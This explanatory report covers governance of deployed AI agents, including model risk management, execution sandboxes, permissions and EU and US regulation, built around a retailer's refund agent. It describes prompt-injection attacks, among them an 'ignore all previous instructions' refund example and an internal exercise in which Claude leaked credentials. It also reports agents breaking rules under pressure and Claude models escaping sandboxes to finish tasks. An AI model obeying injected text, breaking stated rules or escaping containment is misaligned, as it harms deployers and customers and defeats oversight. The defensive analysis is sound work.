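# Governance frameworks for deployed AI agents: model governance, execution sandboxes and general requirements

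## What an AI agent is and what the frameworks try to control

An AI agent is a system in which a language model plans and takes actions through software tools, over several steps, towards a goal that a user sets. A language model alone only produces text, but with tools it can change a customer record, send an email, run a program or make a payment. *Governing with agentic AI* (2026), by the OECD Working Group on Agentic AI in Government, contrasts agents, for which a person sets the goal and the boundaries without directing each step, with earlier generative AI, which mainly responds to prompts.

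During 2026, governments, security agencies and companies published frameworks for deployers, the organisations that use agents, whether they built or bought them. The frameworks differ considerably in detail and legal weight, but most of their provisions fall into three categories: governance of the underlying model, isolation of the environment where the agent runs code (the execution sandbox), and general requirements such as limited permissions, logging and human approval.

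### The parts of an agent and the path of one request

The model takes in text and produces text. *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* (2026), Hugging Face's glossary for developers, explains that the model keeps no memory between calls and stops after one answer. The harness is all the software around the model, which supplies its instructions, tools, memory, permissions and logs. The instructions are a standing text that describes the agent's role and limits. A tool is a function that the model can request by name, such as a database lookup. Short-term memory is the running record of the current task, which the harness sends back to the model at every step. Long-term memory is kept in outside storage, and the harness retrieves pieces of it when they seem relevant. Some engineers use "harness" only for the loop that drives the model and call the instructions and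 tool descriptions "scaffolding". The broad sense suits governance better because it includes everything a deployer can change without retraining the model.

The same model can perform very differently in different harnesses. Gertler, Novelli and Floridi (2026), in *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness*, cite a coding test on which Claude Opus 4.5 solved 2% of tasks in one harness and 12% in another. The test had 50 tasks, so the model solved one in the first harness and six in the second. The exact ratio therefore means little, but other comparisons they cite support the same conclusion. On a different benchmark, GPT-4o solved 21.5% of the hard tasks in a specialised harness and 6.7% in a general-purpose one.

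Consider an online retailer with a support agent. The agent reads customers' messages, looks up orders, issues refunds of up to $50 and runs short data-analysis scripts, for instance to count which products drew the most complaints this week. A customer writes that a mug arrived broken and asks for her $18 back. The cycle that follows is the one in Anthropic's *How tool use works*, a manual from the developer of the Claude models:

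1. The harness sends the model the instructions, a description of each tool and the customer's message.
2. The model returns a structured request: the name of the order-lookup tool, with the order number as its input. Nothing has yet happened in the retailer's systems.
3. The harness runs the lookup with the retailer's credentials and adds the result to the record.
4. The model receives the longer record and returns a request to refund $18 on that order.
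5. The harness carries out the refund, or refuses it, and reports the outcome to the model.
6. The model returns an ordinary reply with no tool request. The loop ends and the customer gets her answer.

Anthropic writes, "The model never runs anything on its own." Ordinary software can always check the model's request before it runs, and many of the frameworks' controls operate at that point.

Where the retailer puts its $50 limit therefore matters. A limit written in the instructions is just one more piece of text that influences the model's output, whereas a limit coded into the refund tool blocks a $1,000 request regardless of that output. But if the code checks each refund separately, it still allows twenty refunds of $50.

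### How the support agent can go wrong

The simplest failure is a misunderstanding, as when the agent confuses two orders or misreads the returns policy. Memory can also cause errors. *MemEvoBench* (2026), a set of tests for agents misled by their memory, includes an agent that remembers giving full refunds for lost parcels and extends them to customers who signed for the goods, and another that treats past small refunds as a general cost-saving rule. An agent can also reason correctly from a false fact. Modern Retail's *From Boll & Branch to Bogg, brands are battling a surge* describes a shopper who claimed that sheets had arrived torn and sent photographs that appeared to be AI-generated. A support agent that accepts photographs as proof would have paid, but the company's staff asked for a video call, and the shopper never answered.

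Agents sometimes break rules they have already seen. *Unfinished-Bench* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 open models (models whose weights anyone can download) in simulated organisations, on tasks that an agent could finish only by breaking a rule. The agents broke the rule in 32.2% of runs when it was in an internal document, and in 4.7% when the user stated it in the request. Those rates rose to 43.6% and 8.5% when the agents were told to see the task through and sent back to work if they stopped. In 98.3% of the document-rule violations under that pressure, the rule had already appeared on the agent's screen, so ignorance of the rule explains almost none of them. Every task forced the conflict and no approver was available, so these rates should not be expected in daily business. But a retailer that keeps its refund policy in a staff handbook and trusts an agent to follow it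 is relying on the kind of rule that the agents broke most.

Prompt injection is text in the material an agent reads that the agent wrongly treats as an instruction. OpenAI's *A practical guide to building agents* gives an example close to the retailer's case: a message that tells the agent to ignore all previous instructions and refund $1,000 to the sender. An attacker can also put the text in a gift note, a product review or an attached file, which the agent reads while doing something else. Security specialists call this indirect prompt injection.

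David C, in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, a December 2025 post for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, traced the weakness to the way language models work. A database can keep commands separate from data, but a language model receives both as one stream of text and predicts what comes next, so it has no firm boundary to enforce. Training and filters make a successful attack less likely, but David C doubted that they would ever reduce the odds to zero. OpenAI's *Designing agents to resist prompt injection* reproduces a 2025 attack on ChatGPT that worked 50% of the time in testing when the user asked for research on the day's emails. Newer models do better, but unevenly. TechRepublic's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reported that in OpenAI's tests GPT-5.6 failed rarely against attacks typed into the chat and more often against attacks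 that arrived through tools and outside content, and a support agent is regularly exposed to both.

David C advised assuming that some injections will succeed and limiting what they can achieve. He passed on a rule of thumb that an agent's privileges should drop to those of whoever wrote the text it is processing. This works well for order lookups, since an agent reading a customer's message should see only that customer's orders. Refunds are harder because customers can't issue them, so a strict reading of the rule would take away the refund tool and leave the agent with little to do. A workable compromise is for the tool's own code to check that the order belongs to the logged-in customer, that the amount is within the limit and that the money goes back to the original card.

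The remaining way an agent can fail is by having too much access, which also makes the other failures worse. The principle of least privilege is to give an agent only the access its task needs, for only as long as it needs it. Violations are easy to overlook. Suppose the lookup tool opens any order whose number the agent supplies. A stranger who guesses or finds a number can then read someone else's address just by asking. One retail agent, built during a test run in *$\tau^\tau$-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for constructing agents from start to finish, guards against this in code. It checks identity and ownership at each call, because an order number does not prove who is asking.

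### Action-space, autonomy and reversibility

Action-space and autonomy describe how much a deployer has delegated to an agent. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), defines both terms. Action-space is the range of actions open to the agent, which depends on its tools and what it is permitted to do with them. Autonomy is how far the agent decides for itself how to reach its goal, which depends on its instructions and on human involvement.

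An agent's action-space and its autonomy can change independently. If the retailer removes only the refund tool, the action-space shrinks but the autonomy stays the same, because the agent still plans its own work even though it can no longer pay anyone. If the retailer keeps the tool but requires an employee to approve each refund, the action-space stays the same and the autonomy falls. This second arrangement, called an approval checkpoint, takes staff time on every refund, and its protection depends on how carefully the employee reads each request. Removing the tool has no running cost, and no wording in a customer's message can bring the tool back.

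Whether an action deserves a checkpoint depends largely on whether the retailer can undo it. If the agent enters a wrong delivery address, someone can restore the old one, provided the system has kept it and they notice before the parcel leaves. A refund is harder to recover because the customer already has the money. If the agent emails one customer's address to another, the retailer cannot undo the disclosure.

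Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports on almost a million tool calls by its customers' agents. Of these, 0.8% appeared irreversible, and 73% appeared to have a person involved in some way. Claude made these classifications from single calls, without seeing the rest of the session. Nearly half of the calls came from software engineering, where undoing a change is routine, and customer service made up no more than a few per cent. Anthropic's example of an irreversible action is sending an email to a customer. The retailer's agent does this all day, so its share of irreversible actions is surely far above 0.8%.

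### What each of the three heads can limit

Model governance is the process by which an organisation selects, tests, approves, records, updates and retires the models it relies on. For the retailer, it mainly affects misunderstanding and, to a lesser degree, how easily an injection succeeds. The choice of model makes a large difference. Lee and colleagues tested models under pressure to finish and found that they broke document rules in between 1.0% and 89.7% of runs, depending on the model. In *Business Arena* (2026), a simulated marketplace that fines agents for trading without required approvals, Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 incurred no penalised violations, while MiniMax M2.5 averaged 22.7.

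However, a good score in one setting does not guarantee a good score in another. DeepSeek V4 Pro was in the law-abiding half of the models in *Unfinished-Bench* but averaged 17.4 violations in *Business Arena*. The two count violations differently, so the results do not contradict each other, but a retailer's view of the model would depend heavily on which one it had read. A small set of the deployer's own tests is not enough either. The retail agent from *$\tau^\tau$-Bench* passed all ten of its own tests but failed two-fifths of an unseen set, on parts of the policy that the ten tests did not cover.

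An execution sandbox is an isolated computing environment that limits which files, networks, credentials and resources an agent's code can reach. In the example, the agent writes its own data-analysis scripts, so nobody has reviewed them. A mistaken or injected script could delete files, copy stored passwords or send the customer list to an outside address. In a sandbox that holds only this week's complaints and has no network connection, the same script can do little more than spoil the analysis. How well the sandbox contains a script depends on the isolation technology.

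The sandbox does not prevent a bad refund, because the retailer deliberately lets the agent issue refunds from inside it. Gertler and colleagues distinguish more generally between sandboxing, which sets the outer boundary, and permissions, which govern what the agent may do inside that boundary without asking, and they note that either can fail while the other holds. They therefore object to any disclosure that reports a single "security layer", since a reader cannot tell which of the two failures the system is exposed to.

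General requirements are the baseline controls that a framework asks of every agent within its scope, and they are the category that covers the refund tool. Limited permissions confine the agent to the orders of the customer it is serving. Giving the agent its own identity, separate from any employee's account, lets the retailer tell the agent's refunds from those of its staff. Logs make a run of odd refunds visible, and a way to stop the agent lets the retailer end the run. These controls are poor at catching a single plausible mistake. A $40 refund to the right customer for goods that were never damaged passes every permission check and looks normal in the log, so only better judgement by the model or a person would catch it.

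### Two meanings of "sandbox"

Policy texts also use "sandbox" to mean a regulatory sandbox, a programme in which a firm tries out a product under a regulator's supervision, often with tailored guidance or some relief from the usual rules. This use of the term does not imply any technical isolation. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority opened a well-known regulatory sandbox for financial firms in 2016, and the EU's AI Act provides for AI regulatory sandboxes in the member states.

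The retailer could have either kind of sandbox without the other. It could run its scripts in a locked-down container without involving a regulator. Or it could join a regulator's programme and let the agent act on live accounts and real money, since firms often join to try a product on real customers. A promise that agents will operate "in a sandbox" therefore means little unless the reader knows which kind the writer means.

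### What binds a deployer

The texts that contain these demands differ greatly in force. A statute binds everyone within its scope, and a court or regulator can penalise a breach. It can apply to agents without mentioning them. Inside Retail's *Why retailers can't escape responsibility for AI chatbots* explains that Australian consumer law holds retailers responsible for what their chatbots tell customers, so a company can be in breach if its bot wrongly denies someone a refund. Statutes written for AI leave much of the agent's machinery unspecified. Gertler and colleagues found documentation duties relevant to the harness in the EU's AI Act and in the laws of Colorado and South Korea, but no common format for documenting a harness.

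A policy opinion is a statement by government bodies of the direction they want officials and industry to take. Chinese ministries often issue them. An opinion usually carries no penalties of its own, but firms have reason to follow it because funding, inspections and later binding rules tend to match it.

Voluntary guidance, such as IMDA's framework, makes recommendations, so a retailer that ignores it breaks no law. After an accident, though, a court or an insurer may ask why the retailer ignored well-known advice. A technical standard is a specification precise enough to check a system against. ETSI, the European standards body, sets baseline security requirements for AI in TS 104 223, the standard David C linked to his advice on prompt injection. Standards are also voluntary unless a statute refers to one or a large customer requires it.

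A contract binds only those who sign it, but it can cover details that legislation would not. The retailer can require its model supplier to give notice before changing the model, keep logs for a fixed period and bear part of the cost of mistaken refunds. The customer with the broken mug is not a party to that contract, so if the agent misinforms her about her rights, her claim is against the retailer, which must then recover what it can from the supplier.

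## Model governance before agent-specific rules, up to 2025

Model governance is older than the other two kinds of control. Banks developed most of its steps for credit scores and price forecasts, years before language models could use tools. Companies that deploy agents can follow the same steps in roughly the same order: list the models in use, choose one for the task, test it, approve it, record the exact version, monitor it, review changes and retire it.

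### Replacing the model behind the retailer's agent

Suppose the retailer's supplier announces that it will shut down the model behind the support agent in three months, and names a replacement. The retailer has to decide whether the replacement may talk to customers and issue refunds.

Model governance starts with an inventory of every model an organization relies on. The Federal Reserve and OCC's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011), known to bankers as SR 11-7, describes what an entry should contain: the model's purpose, any restrictions on its use, its inputs, the people responsible for it, when it was last updated and how long it should stay valid. (The OCC, or Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, supervises national banks in the United States.) If a retailer is replacing the model behind its support agent, the inventory might show that the old model also sorts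 incoming email, so the switch affects more than the support agent.

The retailer can compare the successor, which is the obvious candidate, with a rival supplier's model on price, speed and how reliably it follows rules. Public benchmarks help to draw up a shortlist, but the same models can rank very differently on two tests of rule-following, so the retailer also needs its own tests.

The Federal Reserve and OCC had a useful method for those tests, called parallel outcomes analysis. A bank compares the old and new versions of a model against the same real outcomes, and if the new version does no better, it probably needs more work before it replaces the old one. The retailer could run both models on 300 past conversations for which its staff have already decided the right answer, with the tools connected to a copy of the order system. It should add some hard cases, such as a request for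 $51, an order that belongs to somebody else and a gift note with an injected instruction. A language model can answer the same message differently on different days, so each case needs several runs.

Even if the new model makes no mistakes in 300 independent, representative cases, the retailer can be 95% confident only that the true error rate is below about 1%. With 10,000 refund requests a month, the model could still make up to about 100 wrong decisions a month.

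Approval should come from someone who did not build the agent. The Federal Reserve and OCC asked for "effective challenge", meaning criticism from informed people with the incentive, competence and influence to get a model changed. They also said that if testing reveals significant faults, a bank should either keep the model out of use or permit it only under very tight constraints. The retailer might likewise let the successor look up orders immediately but limit its refunds to $20 for the first month.

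The version record then lists the exact model identifier, model settings, instructions, tool descriptions and harness version that the retailer approved. The exact identifier is needed because a supplier can release several versions under one brand name. If a customer later disputes a refused refund, the record and the logs together show which combination of model and instructions produced the refusal.

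Monitoring begins when the model serves its first real customer. The retailer can send 5% of conversations to the new model and track its refund rate, complaints and how often staff override its decisions. The Federal Reserve and OCC treated a high override rate as a sign that a model needed revision. A low rate is harder to interpret because staff may not be checking the decisions.

Under the 2011 guidance, banks reviewed each model at least once a year and validated material changes before putting them into use. For an agent, the retailer also has to treat an edited instruction, an extra tool or a higher refund limit as a material change, because each can alter what the agent does as much as a new model can. Singapore's 2026 framework for agents includes triggers for this kind of review.

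To retire the old model, the retailer revokes its credentials, keeps its logs and test results, and marks its inventory entry as retired. But once the supplier has switched the old model off, the retailer can't go back to it if the new one performs poorly. The Federal Reserve and OCC told banks to have a contingency plan for the loss of a vendor's model. For the retailer, that means either a second model that has already passed the tests or enough staff to answer customers by hand.

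### The bank guidance and its replacement

SR 11-7 defined a model more narrowly, as a method that turns input data into quantitative estimates, such as the chance that a borrower will default. It attributed model risk to errors in a model and to the misuse of a sound one, for instance by applying it to a product it wasn't designed for.

They also expected banks to apply the same principles to bought models as to their own. A bank was to obtain evidence of the design, test results and a statement of limitations from the vendor, then validate its own use of the product. If the vendor kept the code secret, the bank could vary the inputs to see how the outputs changed, and compare them with another model's outputs. Deployers of hosted language models are mostly in this position today.

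On 17 April 2026 the US banking agencies withdrew SR 11-7. Its successor, the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), or SR 26-2, is mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It keeps effective challenge, validation and monitoring but drops the annual review. Supervisors will not criticize a bank solely for departing from the guidance, but they can still act on unsafe practices that result from poor model management. Most importantly for agents, a footnote excludes generative and agentic AI as "novel and rapidly evolving", so a bank must work out suitable controls for them from its general risk management. In the accompanying bulletin, *Model Risk Management* (2026), the OCC promised a request for information on how banks use AI, including agents.

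American Banker's *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* objected that bankers would now have to sort out agentic AI for themselves. That is true, but the earlier guidance, SR 11-7, had never fitted agents well. A reply to a customer is not a quantitative estimate, so on a strict reading SR 11-7 did not cover support agents either. CNA's *US bank regulators ramp up scrutiny of AI use at financial companies* reported in June 2026, citing unnamed sources, that examiners were still scrutinizing AI, relying on existing rules for model risk, vendors and consumer protection, and asking banks whether they had "kill switches".

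The OCC filled part of the gap on 4 November with a framework for its own examiners, which creates no new duties for banks. According to Steptoe's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework For AI And Autonomous Agents In Banking* (2026), the OCC accepts that validating a system once before launch may not be enough if its outputs vary from run to run, or if its behaviour changes when a vendor updates the model or someone edits the prompt. Examiners may sort uses into four tiers by factors such as autonomy, reversibility and the consequences of a wrong decision. Legal 500's *Hallucinated Fees And Rates As A Compliance Risk* (2026) notes that the OCC's examples put real-time credit decisions in the highest tier and agent-initiated messages to customers in the second-highest.

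### The NIST framework and ISO/IEC 42001

Outside banking, two documents from 2023 spread similar habits. The AI Risk Management Framework, from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), is voluntary and applies to any industry. It sorts the work into four functions:

- **Govern** covers policies, accountability, an inventory of AI systems and plans for decommissioning them.
- **Map** covers the setting: what the system is for, whom it affects and which parts come from other companies.
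- **Measure** covers testing, both before release and in use.
- **Manage** covers the response, from ranking the risks to switching off a system that behaves in unintended ways.

NIST's framework applies to the AI system in its context of use, which is wider than the model. A retailer that applied the Map function carefully would list the refund tool and ask who could lose money through it. But the framework is general and does not specify what the tool should check before it issues a refund. Researchers at Berkeley later wrote a profile to adapt the framework to agents.

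ISO/IEC 42001 is an international standard for an AI management system, meaning the policies, roles and routines through which an organisation runs its AI work. An organisation that adopts it sets an AI policy, assesses risks and effects on people, selects controls, audits itself and corrects the problems it finds. An accredited body can then certify the management system. Glassman (2026), in *Agentic AI Governance Doesn't Have to Be Complicated*, advises companies to build on NIST's framework for its widely used vocabulary, or on ISO/IEC 42001 when customers expect a certificate.

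A certificate of this kind is evidence that the retailer has a process for finding and treating risks, but it is weak evidence about any particular agent. An auditor may sample the records for the support agent to check whether the retailer followed its own procedure, but the retailer can follow a well-documented procedure and still set a poor refund limit.

### How the EU's AI Act reaches agents

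The EU's AI Act has no separate set of rules for agents. Some of its duties fall on whoever makes the underlying model, and others depend on what the finished system is for.

Makers of general-purpose models, such as those behind most agents, must document the model and give the companies that build on it enough information to understand its capabilities and limits. Makers of the most capable models must also assess and reduce systemic risks, test the model against attack, report serious incidents and protect it from theft. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* is the company's public account of how it meets these further duties under a code of practice that accompanies the Act. These duties address large-scale harms, so they do little about a mistaken refund. The rules give the retailer better documentation for its own tests, but no right to keep an old version running.

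The heavier duties on finished systems depend on how the systems are used. A support agent that answers questions about orders is not normally high-risk, although customers must be able to tell they are dealing with AI. If the retailer uses an agent to screen job applicants or judge whether a shopper should get credit, that agent is high-risk, even if it has the same model and much the same harness.

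For a high-risk system, the Act requires automatic logging and a design that lets people monitor the system, override its output and stop it. Mayer Brown's *Contracting To Address Agentic AI Governance* (2026) describes the separate roles of developer and deployer. The developer may have to train and test the system, maintain technical documentation and logs, and supply instructions for use. The deployer decides how to use the system, follows those instructions and informs the people affected. The deployer must also assign competent people to oversee the system and keep the logs it controls for at least six months. A company that builds its own agent on a bought model can hold both roles.

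The dates for all this moved in the summer of 2026. Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* explains that an amending regulation, in force since 27 July, postponed the high-risk duties because the technical standards that companies needed to show compliance were not ready. Papers that give August 2026 for those duties are therefore out of date. The main dates now are:

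| Date | What applies from then |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Bans on prohibited uses |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties on makers of general-purpose models |
| 2 August 2026 | Telling people that they are dealing with a chatbot; enforcement powers of the EU's AI Office |
| 2 December 2027 | Duties for stand-alone high-risk uses, such as employment, education and credit |
| 2 August 2028 | Duties for high-risk AI inside regulated products, such as toys and medical devices |

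Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* specifies that the delay covers sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III of the Act. Those sections contain the rules on logging, human oversight and deployers, so the parts of the Act most relevant to a high-risk agent do not yet apply.

One exemption could also matter a great deal for agents. Cooley notes that a high-risk system lawfully on the market before its deadline can stay there without new obligations unless its design changes significantly after the deadline, in which case the full duties apply. Suppliers often replace language models, sometimes within a year. If a new underlying model counts as a significant change, few agents will keep the exemption for long. If it does not, an agent could keep the exemption even after it has little in common with the version that first qualified.

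### OpenAI's proposals of 2023

OpenAI, which was building agents itself, published the first detailed proposals for governing them in 2023. *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems*, by Shavit, Agarwal and colleagues, divided responsibility among the model's developer, the deployer that builds a system around it, and the user. In one example, an assistant told to buy ingredients for a Japanese cheesecake instead buys an expensive plane ticket to Japan. A more reliable model, an approval step, a more cautious user or an airline that insisted on a person's consent would each have prevented the purchase. Because each party can blame the others, the paper called for agreement in advance on what each should do, and it suggested seven practices.

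The first was to test whether the agent suits its task, because small error rates compound over many steps. If each step succeeds 99% of the time and the steps are independent, an agent completes a 20-step task without error only about 82% of the time. The deployer should therefore test single steps, especially risky ones such as payments, and then the whole task in conditions close to real use.

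The second practice was to limit the actions an agent could take and require human approval for the most serious ones. The paper warned that a person who has to approve many requests quickly may stop reviewing them properly, and that an agent blocked from taking an action might email someone and persuade them to take it. It recommended network controls and sandboxes as a further barrier, but expressed doubt that existing sandboxes would hold very capable agents.

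Third, developers should give models cautious defaults, such as a presumption that users would rather not spend money. Fourth, users should be able to see a record of the agent's actions and, where possible, its reasoning, although a model's written reasoning does not always match how it reached its answer. Fifth, a second AI system should monitor the first. This can double the computing cost, and a prompt injection that takes over the agent may also take over the monitor.

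The remaining two were attribution and interruption. An agent in a high-stakes transaction could carry an identifier that can be traced to a responsible person or company. Users should also be able to stop an agent, and any agents it has started, at any time. The agent should have a plan for unfinished work. For example, if someone halts an agent that has sent two of five meeting invitations, a prepared script could notify those two guests that the meeting may not happen.

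Several of these practices are now common in advice to deployers. Singapore's framework includes approval checkpoints and limits on tool access, and Glassman mentions a NIST initiative on identity and authorisation for agents. Mayer Brown recommends that contracts provide for sandboxing, transaction caps, tool-call logs and human approval. Steptoe reads the OCC's framework as implying that effective oversight may require the power to suspend an agent promptly. The OpenAI paper's influence on this advice is hard to determine, since security engineers were limiting permissions and keeping logs long before 2023. Cautious defaults are harder for deployers to adopt because they depend largely on how the developer trained the model.

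The paper's biggest gap was security. Shavit and colleagues stated that none of their practices covered protecting agents from hijacking by attackers, though they expected this to be a significant challenge. Prompt injection has since become a central topic in governance frameworks for agents.

### What an approved model can still do

Much governance in this period assumed that an organisation with a well-governed model would have a well-governed system. This is often nearly true for a credit score, because the model produces a number and the bank's ordinary procedures determine what happens next. An agent has more steps between the model's output and its effects. Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D (2026), in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, distinguish the model's output from the agent's decision, and both from the action. A test of the model examines the output,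 but the harness and permissions determine whether that output becomes a payment.

Steptoe points out that a change in an agent's authority can alter its risk even when the model stays the same. If the retailer raises the refund limit from $50 to $500, earlier tests of the model remain valid, but the largest single mistake now costs ten times as much. The OCC compares a simple agent that can start customer transactions with a more sophisticated model that only drafts internal documents. The simple agent may well be the greater risk. SR 11-7 already covered the risk that people misuse a sound model, but banks applied this idea mostly to what a model was used for and much less to what it was permitted to do.

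Glassman gives an example from consulting work in which a consumer business gave its service agent a generous budget for customer credits but put no one person in charge of it. The credits rose for weeks while each team assumed that another was watching. The company solved the problem with a named owner, a ceiling and a weekly report, apparently without needing to change the model. Model testing would not have revealed this failure, although the example is one adviser's anecdote and comes without figures.

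The other difficulty is that the deployer often does not control the model. It cannot inspect a hosted model, and it can keep a fixed version only as long as the supplier offers one. PYMNTS's *OCC Brings Agentic AI Into Bank Examinations* reports a warning from the law firm Polsinelli that a vendor may switch the underlying model, or add agents to an existing product, under a contract written before either was possible. The firm recommends that banks insist on notice of material changes. Notice would give the retailer time to rerun its 300 cases, but it would not let the retailer refuse the change. A retailer that downloads an open model can freeze it, but must then run and secure the model itself.

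Testing by the supplier does not close this gap. Shavit and colleagues wrote that a developer could not guarantee a model's behaviour to the companies that build on it, and this is still true despite large improvements in the models since 2023. Dependence on one supplier also means that many failures can happen at once. Shavit and colleagues describe a lender whose chatbot normally fails on 1% of loan applications. A few employees handle those cases, but if a fault disables every copy of the chatbot at once, they face all the applications.

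Model testing still matters, because the model has a large influence on how often things go wrong. Suppose the retailer receives 10,000 refund requests a month and the average wrong refund is $20. A model that wrongly pays 1% of requests costs the retailer $2,000 a month, and one that wrongly pays 3% costs $6,000. The $50 limit does little to narrow that difference, since nearly all of the wrong refunds are below it. The gap between real models can be far wider, as it was in the simulated organisations described earlier. Choosing a better model is probably the most effective way for a deployer to reduce frequent, small and plausible mistakes.

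Relying on the model is harder to justify for rare, expensive mistakes. With no limit in the refund tool, a single injected request for $10,000 would cost more than a month of the worse model's ordinary errors. An average error rate from testing is also a poor guide to what an attacker can do, because attackers do not send a random sample of messages. An attacker who finds wording that works will use it again, and the retailer's loss will then depend on the tool's limits and how soon an employee notices.

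## How companies came to run agents inside sandboxes, 2025 to 2026

Testing a model before approving it does not let a deployer review the programs an agent will write later. The retailer's support agent writes a new analysis script every week. Coding agents, which edit programmers' files and run commands for them, continually produce unreviewed code. During 2025 and 2026, the makers of coding agents relied less on users to approve each command and began to confine the commands in execution sandboxes. The large cloud providers expanded their sandbox services for other companies' agents over the same period.

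### Why approving each command was not enough

NVIDIA's *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk* points out that a coding agent on a programmer's computer normally has the programmer's permissions. The agent can open the same files, use the same saved passwords and reach the same servers. Some of the commands it runs come straight from the model, and others start software packages it has just downloaded, which no one at the company has read. NVIDIA regards indirect prompt injection as the main threat, because outsiders may have written much of what the agent reads, including the code and notes in a shared project.

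Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, originally let the model read files freely but asked the user before it changed a file, ran a command or used the network. According to Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products*, approval fatigue appeared within weeks, and users approved about 93% of the requests. An attentive user would have approved the same share if 93% of the requests were harmless, so the approval rate alone does not prove that users were careless.

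Other companies' experience supports the diagnosis, though. *Implementing a secure sandbox for local agents* (Haugland, 2026) describes how users of the coding tool Cursor stopped inspecting requests carefully as approvals piled up, especially when they ran several agents at once. OpenAI's *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) found that a sizable minority of the company's own users had written a standing rule to allow every command beginning with "python". Python is a general-purpose programming language, so that rule allows almost anything. Other users switched to a mode with no restrictions.

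Even an attentive user can approve a harmful action. In an internal exercise in February 2026, an Anthropic researcher sent an employee an ordinary-looking request for help, with a prompt to paste into Claude Code. The prompt mixed routine steps with an instruction to send stored credentials to an outside address. Claude did so in 24 of 25 repeats. The instruction came from the user, so the model's own safeguards had nothing unusual to detect. Anthropic concluded that only limits on file and network access would have stopped the leak.

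### Forms of isolation, from lightest to strongest

Every form of isolation restricts how a program can use the kernel, the core of an operating system, which controls files, memory and network connections. A program gets access to these by sending the kernel a request, called a system call. When an agent's code shares a kernel with other software on the host (the computer that runs the sandbox), a flaw in that kernel may expose the rest of the host. Stronger isolation reduces what the agent's code shares with the host, but is usually slower or less convenient.

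Operating-system process limits are the lightest form of sandbox. The agent's commands run as ordinary processes on the user's computer, but the kernel blocks their access to certain files, connections or system calls. The limits also apply to any program that a command starts. On a Mac, the usual mechanism is Seatbelt. Linux has several, including Landlock for files and seccomp for system calls. The commands still share the kernel with everything else on the computer and can often read much of the disk. This kind of sandbox adds almost no start-up delay because no second system has to start.

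On the Mac, Cursor chose process limits over containers and virtual machines. Haugland explains that containers would have confined the agent to Linux programs, while virtual machines started too slowly and used too much memory. But many routine build and test commands need privileges that a simple sandbox would block. Cursor's agents kept retrying blocked commands until the team changed the harness to report which restriction had caused the failure.

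A container gives a program its own file system, its own list of processes and a limited amount of memory and processor time. All the containers on a host share its kernel. AWS, Amazon's cloud division, says in *Run isolated sandboxes with full lifecycle control* that containers start in seconds, but warns that they need significant extra hardening before they can safely hold untrusted code. AWS was launching a rival product at the time, but the point about the shared kernel is uncontroversial. Adam the Automator, a site for system administrators, also lists the kernel as the part of a standard container open to attack. Containers are popular partly because developers already package their software in them.

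A user-space kernel adds a layer between the contained code and the host. The best-known example is Google's gVisor, an ordinary program that receives the contained code's system calls and handles most of them itself. The code still shares the host's kernel but has much less direct contact with it. Programs that make many system calls run more slowly, and some software that depends on unusual kernel features does not run.

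Google sells gVisor sandboxes through GKE Agent Sandbox. Royal and Hockin (2026), in *Agent Sandbox on GKE is now available for everyone*, report that it can provide 300 sandboxes a second in each cluster of machines, with 90% of requests met within 200 milliseconds. Those speeds depend on a "warm pool" of sandboxes that Google's software has started in advance and that the customer pays to keep ready. Starting a sandbox from nothing takes longer.

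A virtual machine has its own kernel. A program called a hypervisor divides the physical computer among several virtual machines, which share the hardware and the hypervisor but not an operating system. AWS says conventional virtual machines take minutes to start. Micro-virtual machines (microVMs) leave out most of the simulated devices and start much faster. AWS's version, Firecracker, usually starts from a saved copy of a machine that was already running, and AWS describes the launch as near-instant without giving a figure. Microsoft's equivalent, Azure dynamic sessions, uses the company's Hyper-V hypervisor. Kalis (2026), in *Even simpler to Safely Execute AI-generated Code*, promises a session within milliseconds, and Microsoft's *Azure Container Apps dynamic sessions overview* attributes that speed to a pool of ready sessions.

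MicroVMs have practical limits too. AWS caps the ones it launched in June 2026 at 32 GB of memory and eight hours of running time. Software that generates unique values or opens network connections as it starts may also need changes, because every copy resumes from the same saved state.

The last form is a machine in a provider's data centre, where the agent works on a copy of the project. The provider discards the machine afterwards. A mistaken command cannot affect the user's laptop, because the machine is not connected to anything on it. The machine also lacks the user's local files, tools and logins, so someone has to supply whatever the task needs. How well it is separated from other machines depends on the underlying technology. OpenAI's cloud agent, for example, runs in containers.

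A whole machine can separate agents less than a microVM for each session does. In August 2026, AWS added longer-running machines on which several specialised agents can share one working directory (InfoQ, 2026). AWS's *Security model and permissions for Runtime Instances* explains that these machines run in the customer's own account, which changes how AWS and the customer divide the security work.

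How strongly an agent should be isolated depends partly on who is supervising it. Anthropic uses process limits for Claude Code, whose users can mostly read and judge commands. For Claude Cowork, its agent for office work, it chose a full virtual machine on the user's computer, because users such as accountants should not have to assess code. Stronger isolation also becomes more valuable as models improve. Anthropic reports that Claude models have sometimes escaped a sandbox to finish a task, although nobody had asked them to escape.

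But a deployer should not put all its effort into choosing the technology. In Anthropic's experience, widely used components such as gVisor and the hypervisors held up, while the software Anthropic had written around them failed. This is one company's record, but it fits a general pattern in security: attackers have had years to find the flaws in common components, and maintainers have had years to fix them.

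### Settings that determine what a sandbox contains

Two sandboxes built on the same technology can offer very different protection, depending on how the deployer sets them up.

#### File access

The Claude Code sandbox lets the agent read widely but write only in its working folder. This protects other files from damage, but a command may still be able to read a password stored elsewhere on the disk and, if network access is unrestricted, send it out. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) therefore argues that a sandbox must limit both file and network access.

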